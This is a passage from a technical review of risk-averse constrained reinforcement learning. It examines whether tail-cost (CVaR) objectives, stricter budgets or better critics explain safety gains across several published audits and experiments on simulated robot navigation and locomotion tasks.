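Comparing agents with equal return helps show whether the reported gains come from the tail objective or from a stricter cost budget and a better critic. If they come from the objective, agents trained on it should have lower costs in their worst episodes than expected-cost agents with the same return. If they come from the budget and critic, expected-cost agents given both should do equally well.

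Tetteh and Fleming designed their audit, a preprint of October 2026, around this comparison. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR_0.1 is at most 25. They call the tail controllable at held return if some tested policy is tail-safe and earns about as much as a policy with a worse tail, but they set no numerical tolerance for how close the returns must be. They ran each policy for 100 test episodes, using the same list of random seeds for every policy, and each policy always took its average action instead of sampling one.

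### Standard algorithms on navigation tasks

The audit begins with five expected-cost algorithms. The only one not yet introduced, FOCOPS, is a relative of CPO with a simpler update.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.1 | CVaR_0.1 ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
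| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

Cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO had a mean cost below the budget of 25, and it earned about a ninth of the best return on its task. The table is therefore stronger evidence that most of these agents violated their mean-cost constraint than that an acceptable mean hid high costs in the worst episodes.

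The agents also trained for only one million steps, whereas Ray and colleagues trained the same robots for ten million. Short training probably hurts PPO-Lagrangian and CPO most, because they discard their data after each update.

### Stronger constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming next tried four families of stricter constraint in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1:

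- Feasibility gating (13 runs) trains a critic to predict whether a violation lies ahead. Its target is the larger of the current violation signal and the discounted prediction for the next state. In one version, the agent maximises reward where the critic predicts safety and minimises predicted danger everywhere else.
- Budget as state (4 runs) adds the unspent share of the budget to the agent's observations. The share starts at 1 and falls by c/d at each step. Once it is negative, a penalty replaces the reward.
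- A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) keeps SAC-Lagrangian's mean-cost critic but updates the multiplier from the tail of the last ten training episodes, using either their CVaR_0.1 or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- A per-state quantile critic (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of future cost and penalises the highest of them. The multiplier again follows the CVaR_0.1 of recent episodes. This family is the closest to the quantile version of WCSAC.

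*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to include the budget in the state. A limit on the total cost of every episode generally requires a policy that takes past costs into account. A robot that has already used most of its budget should drive more carefully than one that has used none, but an ordinary policy has no input that distinguishes the two situations.

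None of the four families worked. As the penalties grew, return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero while CVaR_0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, return was near zero at every setting and CVaR_0.1 was between 200 and 420. In methods with a multiplier, the agent kept a high return only when the multiplier was close to zero, and then its mean cost was far over budget.

Every run used a single seed. Full post-training tests cover 17 PointGoal1 policies, including one with no constraint, and the rest of the evidence comes from training logs. The CVaR form of the tail-driven multiplier was also noisy, because the CVaR_0.1 of ten episodes is the cost of the worst episode.

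The return of the agents in the audit collapsed, but their tail cost stayed high. This is surprising because a robot that gets no return because it keeps away from hazards should have a low cost, as most of the constrained robots did on DoggoGoal2 in Ji and colleagues' benchmark.

In a later three-seed test on PointGoal2, for example, SAC-Lagrangian had a return of −0.2, a mean cost of 55 and a CVaR_0.1 of 475, so the worst tenth of episodes contained 86% of its cost. A robot that stalls in a hazard for hundreds of steps would produce this pattern, and testing with the average action could prolong the stall by removing random movements that might free the robot.

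These results may therefore reflect failed training as much as a real conflict between safety and reward. Tetteh and Fleming say their experiment does not isolate the cause. They suggest that hazards may lie where the robot needs to cross, which would make it hard to penalise danger without also penalising progress.

### Optimistic exploration: ORAC and OQ-SAC

A heavy cost penalty can also stop an agent from exploring enough to find a route that is both safe and rewarding. McCarthy and colleagues built ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic) to address this. ORAC is the algorithm that found the long route in GuardedMaze more reliably than WCSAC. It trains its policy as WCSAC does but collects data with a modified version of that policy:

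1. Two reward critics estimate the value of an action. ORAC takes their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which favours actions whose reward is uncertain.
2. Several cost critics each predict the quantiles of future cost. ORAC takes the mean prediction for each quantile minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and calculates CVaR from these optimistic values.
3. It lowers the weight on cost if this CVaR is below the limit and raises it if the CVaR is above.
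4. It shifts the robot's action a limited distance in the direction that most improves optimistic reward minus weighted optimistic cost. The size of the shift shrinks to zero over training.

In the same navigation tests as the modified WCSAC, with a budget of 10, ORAC had these results:

| Task | Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.5 | CVaR_0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | ORAC-0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
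| PointGoal1 | ORAC-0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC-0.5 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC-0.25 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

In the same tests, ORAC-0.5's CVaR_0.5 was about two thirds lower than SAC-Lagrangian's on both tasks, and its return was only 3% lower on PointGoal1 and 5% lower on PointButton1. This is the best evidence that an agent with a tail objective can be much safer on navigation tasks at nearly the same return.

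This result is weaker evidence that the tail objective caused the reduction in cost. ORAC-0.5's mean cost fell by 68% and 73% on the two tasks, slightly more than its CVaR_0.5 did, so costs shrank throughout the distribution instead of becoming more even. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its budget on both tasks, and McCarthy and colleagues did not test it with a lower budget.

ORAC's advantage over WCSAC was small. On PointGoal1, the differences in return and tail cost were within the variation between seeds. On PointButton1 with α = 0.5, ORAC met the limit of 10 and WCSAC narrowly missed it (9.6 against 11.9). ORAC's result there depended on tuning, since the four other strengths of optimism tested gave a CVaR_0.5 of 10.3 to 14.3. In the CityLearn building simulation, ORAC had a higher return than WCSAC (−1,299 against −1,418) at nearly the same tail cost. During power cuts, the building was outside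 its temperature band 65% of the time with ORAC and 70% with WCSAC.

Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC into OQ-SAC, short for optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC. It has three reward critics and three cost critics, and each cost critic predicts 16 quantiles. The penalty averages the four highest, so the agent trains on CVaR_0.25, although the audit uses CVaR_0.1. A quarter of each training batch comes from the 10% of stored steps with the highest cost.

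OQ-SAC uses a fixed multiplier for each task, so it penalizes tail cost but does not constrain it, and its updates do not use the budget of 25. The researchers fixed the multiplier after an adaptive version failed in a one-seed test on Ant, where the agent earned a return of 2,715 late in training but its final policy earned −628.

On four navigation tasks, OQ-SAC did no better than the expected-cost baselines, with three seeds per agent:

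| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: CVaR_0.1 | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: CVaR_0.1 | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

PPO-Lagrangian had both a higher return and a lower tail cost than OQ-SAC on three of the four tasks, though some of these differences are small compared with the spread between seeds. None of the agents learned the tasks well, so the comparison provides little evidence about the trade-off between return and tail cost for a competent robot.

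### Locomotion tasks

The results were very different for robots with a speed limit. The next table includes the audit's own version of WCSAC, which has a Gaussian critic, α = 0.1 and a fixed multiplier of 5. The OQ-SAC result on Walker2d uses five seeds, and every other result uses three.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: CVaR_0.1 | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: CVaR_0.1 | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: CVaR_0.1 | WCSAC: return | WCSAC: CVaR_0.1 |
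|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 | 2,756 | 0 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 | 1,016 | 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 | 481 | 34 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and on four of five seeds for Walker2d, where the fifth had a CVaR_0.1 of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on every seed for Ant and Walker2d, so a limit on mean cost was enough on those two tasks. It also had the highest return on Ant. WCSAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah and Ant, but its return on Ant was negative.

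The clearest result at similar return is on HalfCheetah, where OQ-SAC earned 9% less return than PPO-Lagrangian and reduced the tail cost from 581 to zero. However, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was 548 and SAC-Lagrangian's was 308, so neither baseline met its own constraint on mean cost. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 0.0 on this task and a return of 3,025. A mean that rounds to 0.0 implies a CVaR_0.1 below 0.5, so an expected-cost algorithm can match OQ-SAC here when its training succeeds.

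SAC-Lagrangian's poor tail on Hopper also comes from one bad run. Its CVaR_0.1 had a mean of 97 and a standard deviation of 137 across three seeds. Three non-negative numbers can have a standard deviation that large relative to their mean only if two of them are close to zero, so two runs were tail-safe and the third had a CVaR_0.1 of about 290.

Tetteh and Fleming removed OQ-SAC's components one at a time on these two tasks and also trained Lagrangian agents with budgets of 25, 10 and 5. For the Lagrangian agents, the table gives the tail-safe policy with the highest return:

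| Agent | Seeds | HalfCheetah: return | Hopper: return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | 3 | 2,868 | 877 |
| OQ-SAC with a mean-cost penalty | 3 | 2,948 | 1,246 |
| OQ-SAC without the exploratory shift | 3 | 2,908 | 1,162 |
| SAC-Lagrangian with a lower budget | 1 | 1,693 (d = 10) | 1,000 (d = 5) |
| PPO-Lagrangian with a lower budget | 1 | None tail-safe | 1,319 (d = 5) |

Every policy with a return in this table was tail-safe. The full version of OQ-SAC had half as much training on HalfCheetah as its two variants, so its slightly lower return there is not meaningful. The mean-cost variant did at least as well as the variant that kept the CVaR penalty but dropped the shift. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 5 had the highest return of any tail-safe policy.

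These results favour the rival account on Hopper, where stricter mean budgets gave safe tails and good returns. The evidence on HalfCheetah is mixed. SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe at a budget of 10, but its return was 41% lower than OQ-SAC's. PPO-Lagrangian failed at all three budgets. Each agent had only one seed, so the results show that a lower budget can work but not how often it does.

The fixed multiplier may matter more on HalfCheetah than either the tail objective or the exploration. Every agent with a fixed multiplier was tail-safe there, including WCSAC and both OQ-SAC variants, while the two standard Lagrangian agents were not. OQ-SAC's multiplier of 25 is also very large for this task. The robot earns about 2.9 per step, so the penalty for one step over the speed limit is larger than the reward from eight average steps. With such a large penalty, the best policy almost never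 exceeds the limit, whether the penalty applies to the mean or the tail. The audit did not test the OQ-SAC variants with an adaptive multiplier on this task.

### The frequency of safe, high-return episodes

Tetteh and Fleming explain the contrast between the task families by how often an episode is both safe and rewarding. They ran single OQ-SAC policies for 200 episodes each. On HalfCheetah, every episode was within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On Walker2d, 99.5% were within budget, and those had a median return of 2,962. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had returns near zero. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but they made up only 7% of the test episodes.

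They also found that a SAC-Lagrangian policy's episode costs on HalfCheetah fell into separate low and high groups, with 85 of 200 episodes costing more than 250. On PointButton1, costs were more spread out, and only 6 of 200 episodes exceeded 250. HalfCheetah, where SAC-Lagrangian had far more extreme episodes, was also the task on which other agents eliminated the tail.

This account describes the results well, but it partly follows from the definition of tail safety. If the ten highest-cost episodes out of 100 test episodes average 25 or less, at least one of them must be within budget, and so must the 90 lower-cost episodes. A tail-safe policy therefore has at least 91 safe episodes, and if its mean return is high, many of those must have high returns. To predict controllability, researchers would need to measure how often safe, high-return episodes occur before the constraint is tightened,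 then check whether that frequency predicts the outcome.

The audit's hazard-count test comes closer to an experiment on the cause, because it changes the difficulty of one task. The researchers trained OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards, keeping the seed and a multiplier of 0.06 fixed:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
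| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

As the number of hazards rose from one to four to eight, return stayed near 27 while safe episodes became rarer and the cost tail grew, which fits the proposed account. The agent with two hazards never learned the task, which shows how misleading results from a single seed can be. It had a large cost tail even though 94% of its episodes were safe.

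No setting was tail-safe, so the test did not identify a point at which control is lost, and the researchers did not look for one. They used a small multiplier, equal to about two average steps of reward for each unit of cost, and did not raise it for the easier layouts. With one hazard, the worst ten episodes had an average cost of 40.9, not far above the budget of 25, and a larger penalty might have brought them within budget with little loss of return. A proper test would vary the multiplier at each hazard count and compare the best safe returns.

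With eight hazards, the number in the standard task, OQ-SAC had a CVaR_0.1 of 177 despite its tail penalty. The three expected-cost agents that earned similar returns on PointGoal1 had lower values, from 110 to 134.

### WCSAC in other groups' experiments

If WCSAC's advantage is robust, it should also appear when other researchers use it as a baseline. McCarthy and colleagues compared the original quantile version, run with α = 0.5 and five seeds, with the modified version they used in their main tests. Instead of averaging the worst quantiles, the modified version uses the threshold formula for CVaR that Lee and colleagues also used, and learns the threshold separately.

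| Task | WCSAC version | Return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.5 (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Original quantile | 34.9 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
| PointGoal1 | Modified | 33.9 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| PointButton1 | Original quantile | 16.2 | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| PointButton1 | Modified | 14.6 | 7.2 | 13.0 |

The original version exceeded its cost limit on both tasks. Changing only how the agent estimates and optimises CVaR halved the tail cost on PointButton1 and reduced return by 10%. The implementation greatly affected safety under the same nominal objective, as did the choice of safety critic in the journal version of WCSAC.

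Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, compared WCSAC with unconstrained SAC on five navigation tasks. They ended each episode at the first unsafe event, so a violation here means any unsafe event at all, and they tested each policy for 500 episodes:

| Task | SAC: return | SAC: episodes with a violation | WCSAC: return | WCSAC: episodes with a violation |
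|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 4.3% | 2.9 | 0.8% |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 | 51.9% | 19.0 | 6.9% |
| PointGoal1 | 12.6 | 75.3% | 7.8 | 5.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 73.0% | 18.7 | 3.5% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 | 90.8% | 1.1 | 1.3% |

On three tasks, WCSAC had far fewer violations and a slightly higher return. But it lost 38% of the return on PointGoal1 and nearly all of it on DoggoGoal1. Ending episodes early favours the safer agent, because a robot that violates the constraint loses the reward it would have earned later.

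The experiment can't separate the effect of a tail objective from that of a mean objective, because it had no mean-constrained baseline and because early termination made every episode cost either 0 or 1. Apart from discounting, a limit on CVaR is then just a stricter limit on the mean, as it is with the 0-or-1 step costs in Lee and colleagues' navigation tests. The method Zhang and colleagues proposed has no tail objective and instead switches to a separate recovery policy when a pretrained critic predicts danger. On PointGoal1, it earned a return of 14.1 with violations in 3.5% of episodes, better than WCSAC on both measures.

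Jiang and colleagues ran WCSAC on StaticEnv with a limit of 8. They used α = 0.9, which they describe as almost risk-neutral, because it gave the best reward and cost. Their own algorithm adds the accumulated cost to the agent's state and subtracts a penalty from its reward once an episode exceeds the limit. The two agents had similar average reward and cost over five runs. A penalty based on incurred costs can therefore match WCSAC on this task, but the comparison provides almost no evidence about tails.

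### The disagreement over PointGoal

Yang and colleagues reported that quantile WCSAC met a CVaR_0.5 limit of 25 on PointGoal, while no agent in the audit came close to a safe tail cost on the same task. The findings conflict less at high returns, because the WCSAC agent earned 68% less return than unconstrained SAC. They disagree mainly about cautious agents, since tail cost in the audit stayed above 130 even when return had fallen almost to zero.

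Only part of the difference comes from α. A CVaR_0.5 of 25 allows a CVaR_0.1 of up to 125 if all the cost falls in the worst tenth of episodes, but the published averages rule out such an extreme tail for this agent. Its mean cost was 20.8 and its CVaR_0.5 was 22.6, so the better half of its episodes averaged 19.0, and no episode in the worse half can cost less than that. The worst tenth could therefore average at most 37, which would require every other episode in the worse half to cost exactly 19.0. The agent might therefore fail the audit's test, but α can't explain the gap between 37 and 130. An error in the published figures could, and the Gaussian results in the same experiment are already doubtful.

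The simulator and layouts are less likely causes. Yang and colleagues used Safety Gym and the audit used its successor, in which the Point robot moves slightly differently, but both drew new layouts for each episode. SAC-Lagrangian also performed similarly in the two studies, with a return of 23.1 and a mean cost of 40 in Yang and colleagues' study and 25.4 and 48 in the audit.

Training length and implementation differ much more. WCSAC was trained for 4.5 million steps and the audit's agents for one million. PPO-Lagrangian met its mean budget in the longer experiment but not in the shorter one. The audit's quantile agents also set their multiplier from the CVaR_0.1 of recent episodes, whereas WCSAC sets it from the critic's predictions. With untrained robots, that CVaR can be hundreds of units over budget, and the multiplier may grow so fast that the agent never learns to reach the goal.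 Tetteh and Fleming did not run the published quantile version of WCSAC on any navigation task, so they have not directly tested Yang and colleagues' result.

The same questions apply to ORAC's results, since OQ-SAC is based on ORAC and failed on tasks where ORAC did well. McCarthy and colleagues trained ORAC for five million steps with an adaptive multiplier, and they made each simulation step cover more time so that episodes needed only 400 steps. Even so, ORAC-0.5 would fail the audit's test on PointGoal1 at its own budget of 10. It reduced the tail substantially while maintaining return, but the mean cost of its worst tenth of episodes (CVaR_0.1) must be at least its CVaR_0.25 of 12.4. By the same reasoning as for WCSAC, it is at most 23.

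## Whether the gains depend on known hazards, dense cost labels and resets

The simulated tests make safety easier to learn in several ways. The simulator computes cost from the exact positions of the hazards, and the agent's lidar detects the same hazards. The simulator also assigns a cost to every step the agent spends inside a hazard. A violation doesn't damage the robot or end the run, and the environment resets for each new episode. The reported gains may depend on these conditions, however much the objective, the budget and the critic each contributed.

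Tail constraints learn from fewer episodes than mean constraints. Out of 3,000 training episodes, a mean constraint uses all 3,000, while CVaR_0.1 depends on the worst 300. Unknown hazards, sparse cost labels and a lack of resets make costs harder to predict, rarer in the data or harder to collect, so they should hurt a tail constraint first. Tetteh and Fleming's audit partly fits this argument. Their tail-penalised agents succeeded when the cost depended on the robot's own speed, and failed when it depended on objects scattered around the robot.

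But the navigation agents in the audit also had lidar, a cost at every step and unlimited fresh episodes, so these conditions are not sufficient for a safe tail. Nor can the conditions explain on their own why a tail-constrained agent did better than a mean-constrained one, because both trained under them. They might explain a gap between the two that appears in the simulator but not elsewhere. Testing this requires four agents: a tail-constrained and a mean-constrained agent under the favourable condition, and another of each without it.

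### Known hazards

Hiding a hazard from the agent has two opposite effects on a tail constraint, one of which is to make the constraint more useful. Suppose a passage contains a hazard in one episode out of ten, and crossing it then incurs a cost of 20. An agent that can see the hazard can learn, under either a mean or a tail constraint, to avoid the passage only when the hazard is there. For an agent that can't see it, crossing has a mean cost of 2 and a CVaR_0.1 of 20, so a mean budget of 5 allows crossing but a CVaR_0.1 limit of 5 does not.

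GuardedMaze has this structure, but its hidden hazard was easy to learn about because the grid was small and the agent could meet the guard many times in the same place.

The other effect is that hidden hazards make the safety critic less accurate. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, ran into this problem when they replaced the lidar with a camera on six Safety Gym tasks. Their algorithm, Safe SLAC, limits mean cost. It works as follows:

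1. The robot receives a first-person image of 64 by 64 pixels. A neural network combines it with earlier images and actions into a latent state, a compact numerical description of the current situation.
2. The network learns this description by predicting the next image, the next reward and whether the next step will incur a cost.
3. The reward critic, the safety critic and the policy all use the latent state as their input.
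4. The multiplier responds to the total cost of each training episode, not to the safety critic's prediction.

Hogewind and colleagues first tried to set the multiplier from the safety critic's predictions, as SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC do. The predictions were so biased that the agent did not learn safe policies, and standard corrections for the bias did not help. They attribute the bias to the camera's limited view, the reuse of old data and the critic's one-step training targets. Setting the multiplier from the observed cost of whole episodes instead solved the problem.

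This matters for WCSAC, whose multiplier depends on the critic's estimate of the tail. If camera input makes even the predicted mean too inaccurate to use, a predicted CVaR_0.1 is unlikely to be more accurate. SL-SAC avoids this problem in principle because it sets its multiplier from the CVaR of completed episodes, though Keswani and colleagues developed it for other reasons.

With the observed costs, Safe SLAC met the mean budget of 25 on every task except DoggoGoal1, where its mean cost was slightly too high. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate fixed this but also reduced reward. On the other tasks combined, Safe SLAC improved on expected-cost baselines that used the ordinary sensors. An agent could therefore control its mean cost without the lidar.

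On PointPush1, the agent stayed safe but made little progress. Pushing the box blocks the robot's camera, so the robot has to remember where the hazards are. The sensor-based baselines earned far more reward on this task.

LAMBDA, an earlier camera-based algorithm, is the closest thing to a worst-case agent in this experiment. It learns many plausible models of the environment, simulates the future in each one, and trains its safety critic on the highest predicted cost. This guards against errors in its model, whereas a CVaR constraint guards against variation between episodes. Hogewind and colleagues found that LAMBDA left part of its cost budget unused, and that Safe SLAC earned more reward on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2, Safe SLAC needed about 40% more training steps to match LAMBDA's return, then overtook it.

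All of these results are averages over ten test episodes at a time, with three seeds per task, so they don't show how bad the worst episodes were. Hogewind and colleagues suggest a distributional safety critic as future work. Their experiment doesn't compare mean and worst-case constraints, but it shows that a mean constraint can work from images and that the usual way of setting the multiplier may not.

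Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did compare them on a task with a partly hidden hazard. In this simulated navigation task, a wheeled robot must reach a goal without hitting a second robot, which drives to random targets while swinging its arm. The agent observes the position of the second robot's hand but not the angles of its arm joints, so it can't tell exactly where the rest of the arm is. The cost depends on the smallest distance between the two robots. They tuned each algorithm and then trained it with 25 seeds, more than in any of the Safety Gym comparisons.

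The baselines on this task included SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC. Most of the existing algorithms behaved alike, and none learned to move out of the other robot's way. On its face, this supports the sceptical view, because WCSAC's advantage over SAC-Lagrangian in StaticEnv did not carry over to a moving, partly hidden hazard.

Günster and colleagues have a different explanation. The robot must take a detour to stay safe, so the goal conflicts with the constraint, and an algorithm that balances them with a multiplier can get stuck between the two. The team did not run a version with the arm fully visible, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hidden information from that of the conflict.

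Günster and colleagues' own algorithm, D-ATACOM, also uses CVaR but did much better. For each state, it learns a Gaussian distribution of future violations. Before the robot acts, a controller uses the robot's equations of motion to convert the proposed action into one that keeps the predicted CVaR under a threshold. D-ATACOM was the only method that actively avoided collisions. A tail limit can therefore work with a partly hidden hazard when the agent also has a model of its own movement, though they attribute the avoidance mostly to that model.

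In both studies the agent had a restricted view, but the simulator still computed exact costs. Outside a simulator, a designer might have to train a classifier to recognise unsafe steps from human labels. A rough calculation suggests that classifier errors would affect the two kinds of constraint differently. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, a safe episode of 1,000 steps has an average recorded cost of 10. With independent errors, the recorded CVaR_0.1 is about 15.5, so a CVaR_0.1 limit of 25 still leaves room for useful behaviour. Guaranteeing the same tail limit through a constraint on mean cost requires a budget of 2.5, which no policy could meet because false alarms alone average 10.

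Missed hazards are worse for both constraints. If the classifier never recognises one type of hazard, driving through it adds no cost in training, and the agent will do so whenever that earns more reward. The tail of its recorded costs will still look safe. Neither constraint can correct this, because both use the same wrong labels.

### Dense cost labels

When every step inside a hazard incurs a cost, one bad episode can give the critic hundreds of examples of costly steps. In the StaticEnv tests by Yang and colleagues, SAC-Lagrangian's 30 worst episodes contained about 4,250 costly steps. If each episode had ended at the first contact, they would have contained only 30. The difference in useful information is smaller than the difference in step counts, because consecutive steps inside the same hazard are nearly identical.

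Dense labels also let the critic distinguish a brief crossing from a robot that is stuck.

Some tasks assign a single cost to a failure that ends the episode, such as a fall. Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, ended each episode at the first unsafe event. Apart from discounting, every episode then has a total cost of 0 or 1, so a tail limit is just a stricter mean limit. The case for a tail objective therefore depends on costs that vary in size.

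The choice of critic still matters for terminal failures. Suppose the policy fails 1% of the time from some state, a failure has a cost of 1, and α = 0.1. The true CVaR is 0.1, because failures make up a tenth of the worst tenth of outcomes. A Gaussian critic with the correct mean and variance estimates 0.18, which is too cautious. A critic with 25 evenly spaced quantiles estimates zero, because its highest quantile is at 98% and 99% of outcomes have no cost. WCSAC's implicit quantile network avoids this error in principle, because it samples fractions all the way up to 1. The fixed-quantile critic's estimate rises above zero only once the robot reaches a state where failure is more likely, and by then the robot may have fewer safe actions left.

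Lee and colleagues write that the 0-or-1 cost in their navigation tasks makes the problem harder than in their velocity tasks, because the penalty becomes sparse. In the velocity tasks, their agent trains on the robot's speed instead of the simulator's 0-or-1 cost. The speed changes at every step and shows how close the robot is to the limit. In navigation, a robot outside a hazard receives a cost of 0 whether it is one centimetre or several metres away.

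The reasoning is sound, but their results don't test it, because they report costs only for the navigation tasks. A direct test would train the same agent on the same navigation task, once with a graded cost and once with a 0-or-1 cost. Kim and colleagues used both kinds of cost with SDAC, but on different tasks.

In Zhang and colleagues' more informative tests, WCSAC had far fewer violations than unconstrained SAC, so it can reduce violations even when episodes don't contain hundreds of steps that incur a cost. It is unknown whether a mean constraint would have done as well.

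Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, designed an algorithm specifically for terminal failures. The agent receives only a yes-or-no label for whether a state is a failure, such as a fall or a dropped object. Their method, SQRL, trains a safety critic to estimate the discounted probability of failure:

Q_safe(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and γE[Q_safe(s′, a′)] otherwise

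The failure label spreads backwards through this formula. The critic first learns that the step just before a fall is dangerous, then the step before that. Training has two phases:

1. The agent practises an easier task in which failures are acceptable, and trains the critic there.
2. It then learns the real task with the critic as a filter. It samples several actions, discards those whose predicted failure probability is above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted probability.

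Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks: crossing a narrow bridge between lava pits, running with the four-legged Minitaur robot, and turning a cube with a robotic hand. While learning the target task, the agent fell into the lava about 1% of the time. Minitaur, which practised at 0.3 metres per second before having to run at 0.4, fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as with unconstrained SAC. The hand also dropped the cube least often with SQRL, although it turned the cube better with SAC.

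One of the baselines was the worst-case algorithm of Tang and colleagues, which inspired WCSAC's critic. It had more failures than SQRL, even though it went through the same practice phase. So when failures were terminal, a filter based on expected failure probability did better than a worst-case objective. But Tang and colleagues' algorithm applies its objective to reward and has no separate safety signal, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a CVaR constraint on cost would perform. SQRL's advantage may also come from the filter.

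The bridge task also shows that a limit on failure probability can control how cautious an agent is. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent crossed the bridge despite random disturbances to its movement. With a threshold of 0.05, it took the long way around. As α fell, WCSAC's robot in StaticEnv changed its path in the same way.

### Resets and the amount of unsafe experience

A safety critic learns about danger from unsafe experience, and a simulator can supply as much of it as the algorithm needs. In the original WCSAC experiment, Yang and colleagues trained each agent for 100 epochs of 30,000 steps. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so each run had at least 3,000 episodes. With six agents, two tasks and three seeds, the experiment used 108 million steps and at least 108,000 episodes.

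Yang and colleagues plotted cost rates without listing the values, but their test results allow a rough estimate of the cost events, or single costly steps, in one StaticEnv run. The next table multiplies 3,000 episodes by different average costs:

| Average behaviour during training | Cost per episode | Cost events in 3,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the final WCSAC-0.1 policy | 1.4 | 4,200 |
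| Same as the final WCSAC-0.9 policy | 4.2 | 12,600 |
| Exactly on budget | 15 | 45,000 |
| Same as a random policy | 49.1 | 147,300 |

The first row is almost certainly too low for WCSAC-0.1, because the agent starts out behaving much like the random policy. There were also probably well over 3,000 episodes, since many StaticEnv episodes were short. The step penalty would take 200 from the return of a 1,000-step episode, but the trained agents' average returns were close to zero. The axis for StaticEnv's cost rate runs to about 0.20, and a rate that high throughout training would mean 600,000 cost events. A plausible total for one run is therefore in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

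A lower α reduced this exposure, but even at the lowest figure in the table, one robot took thousands of unsafe steps while learning to avoid one fixed hazard. Later experiments were larger, and ORAC used at least 12,500 episodes per run.

Resets also prevent one mistake from dominating the rest of training. When an agent in StaticEnv got stuck in the hazard early on, the simulator moved it to a new starting position at the end of the episode. Without resets, a stuck robot would keep adding similar steps inside the hazard to its memory and learn little about the rest of the task. The constraint would also need a new definition, because CVaR here is an average over episodes, and a robot that never resets has no episodes. A designer could use fixed time periods instead, but violations in neighbouring periods would often have the same cause.

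As an agent becomes safer, it produces fewer of the violations its critic learns from. New safe experience pushes old violations out of the replay buffer, and the critic can start to underestimate risk. To counter this, Günster and colleagues store unsafe steps in a separate failure buffer and include some of them in every training batch. Srinivasan and colleagues worry that the critic will overestimate risk instead. If the data include many falls by an early, reckless policy, a careful action can look dangerous because a reckless one followed it. They therefore train their critic only on recent runs.

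Both remedies are reasonable, and together they show how much a risk estimate depends on which failures the algorithm stores. Researchers can check the estimate in a simulator by running the policy again, but each check on a physical robot risks another failure.

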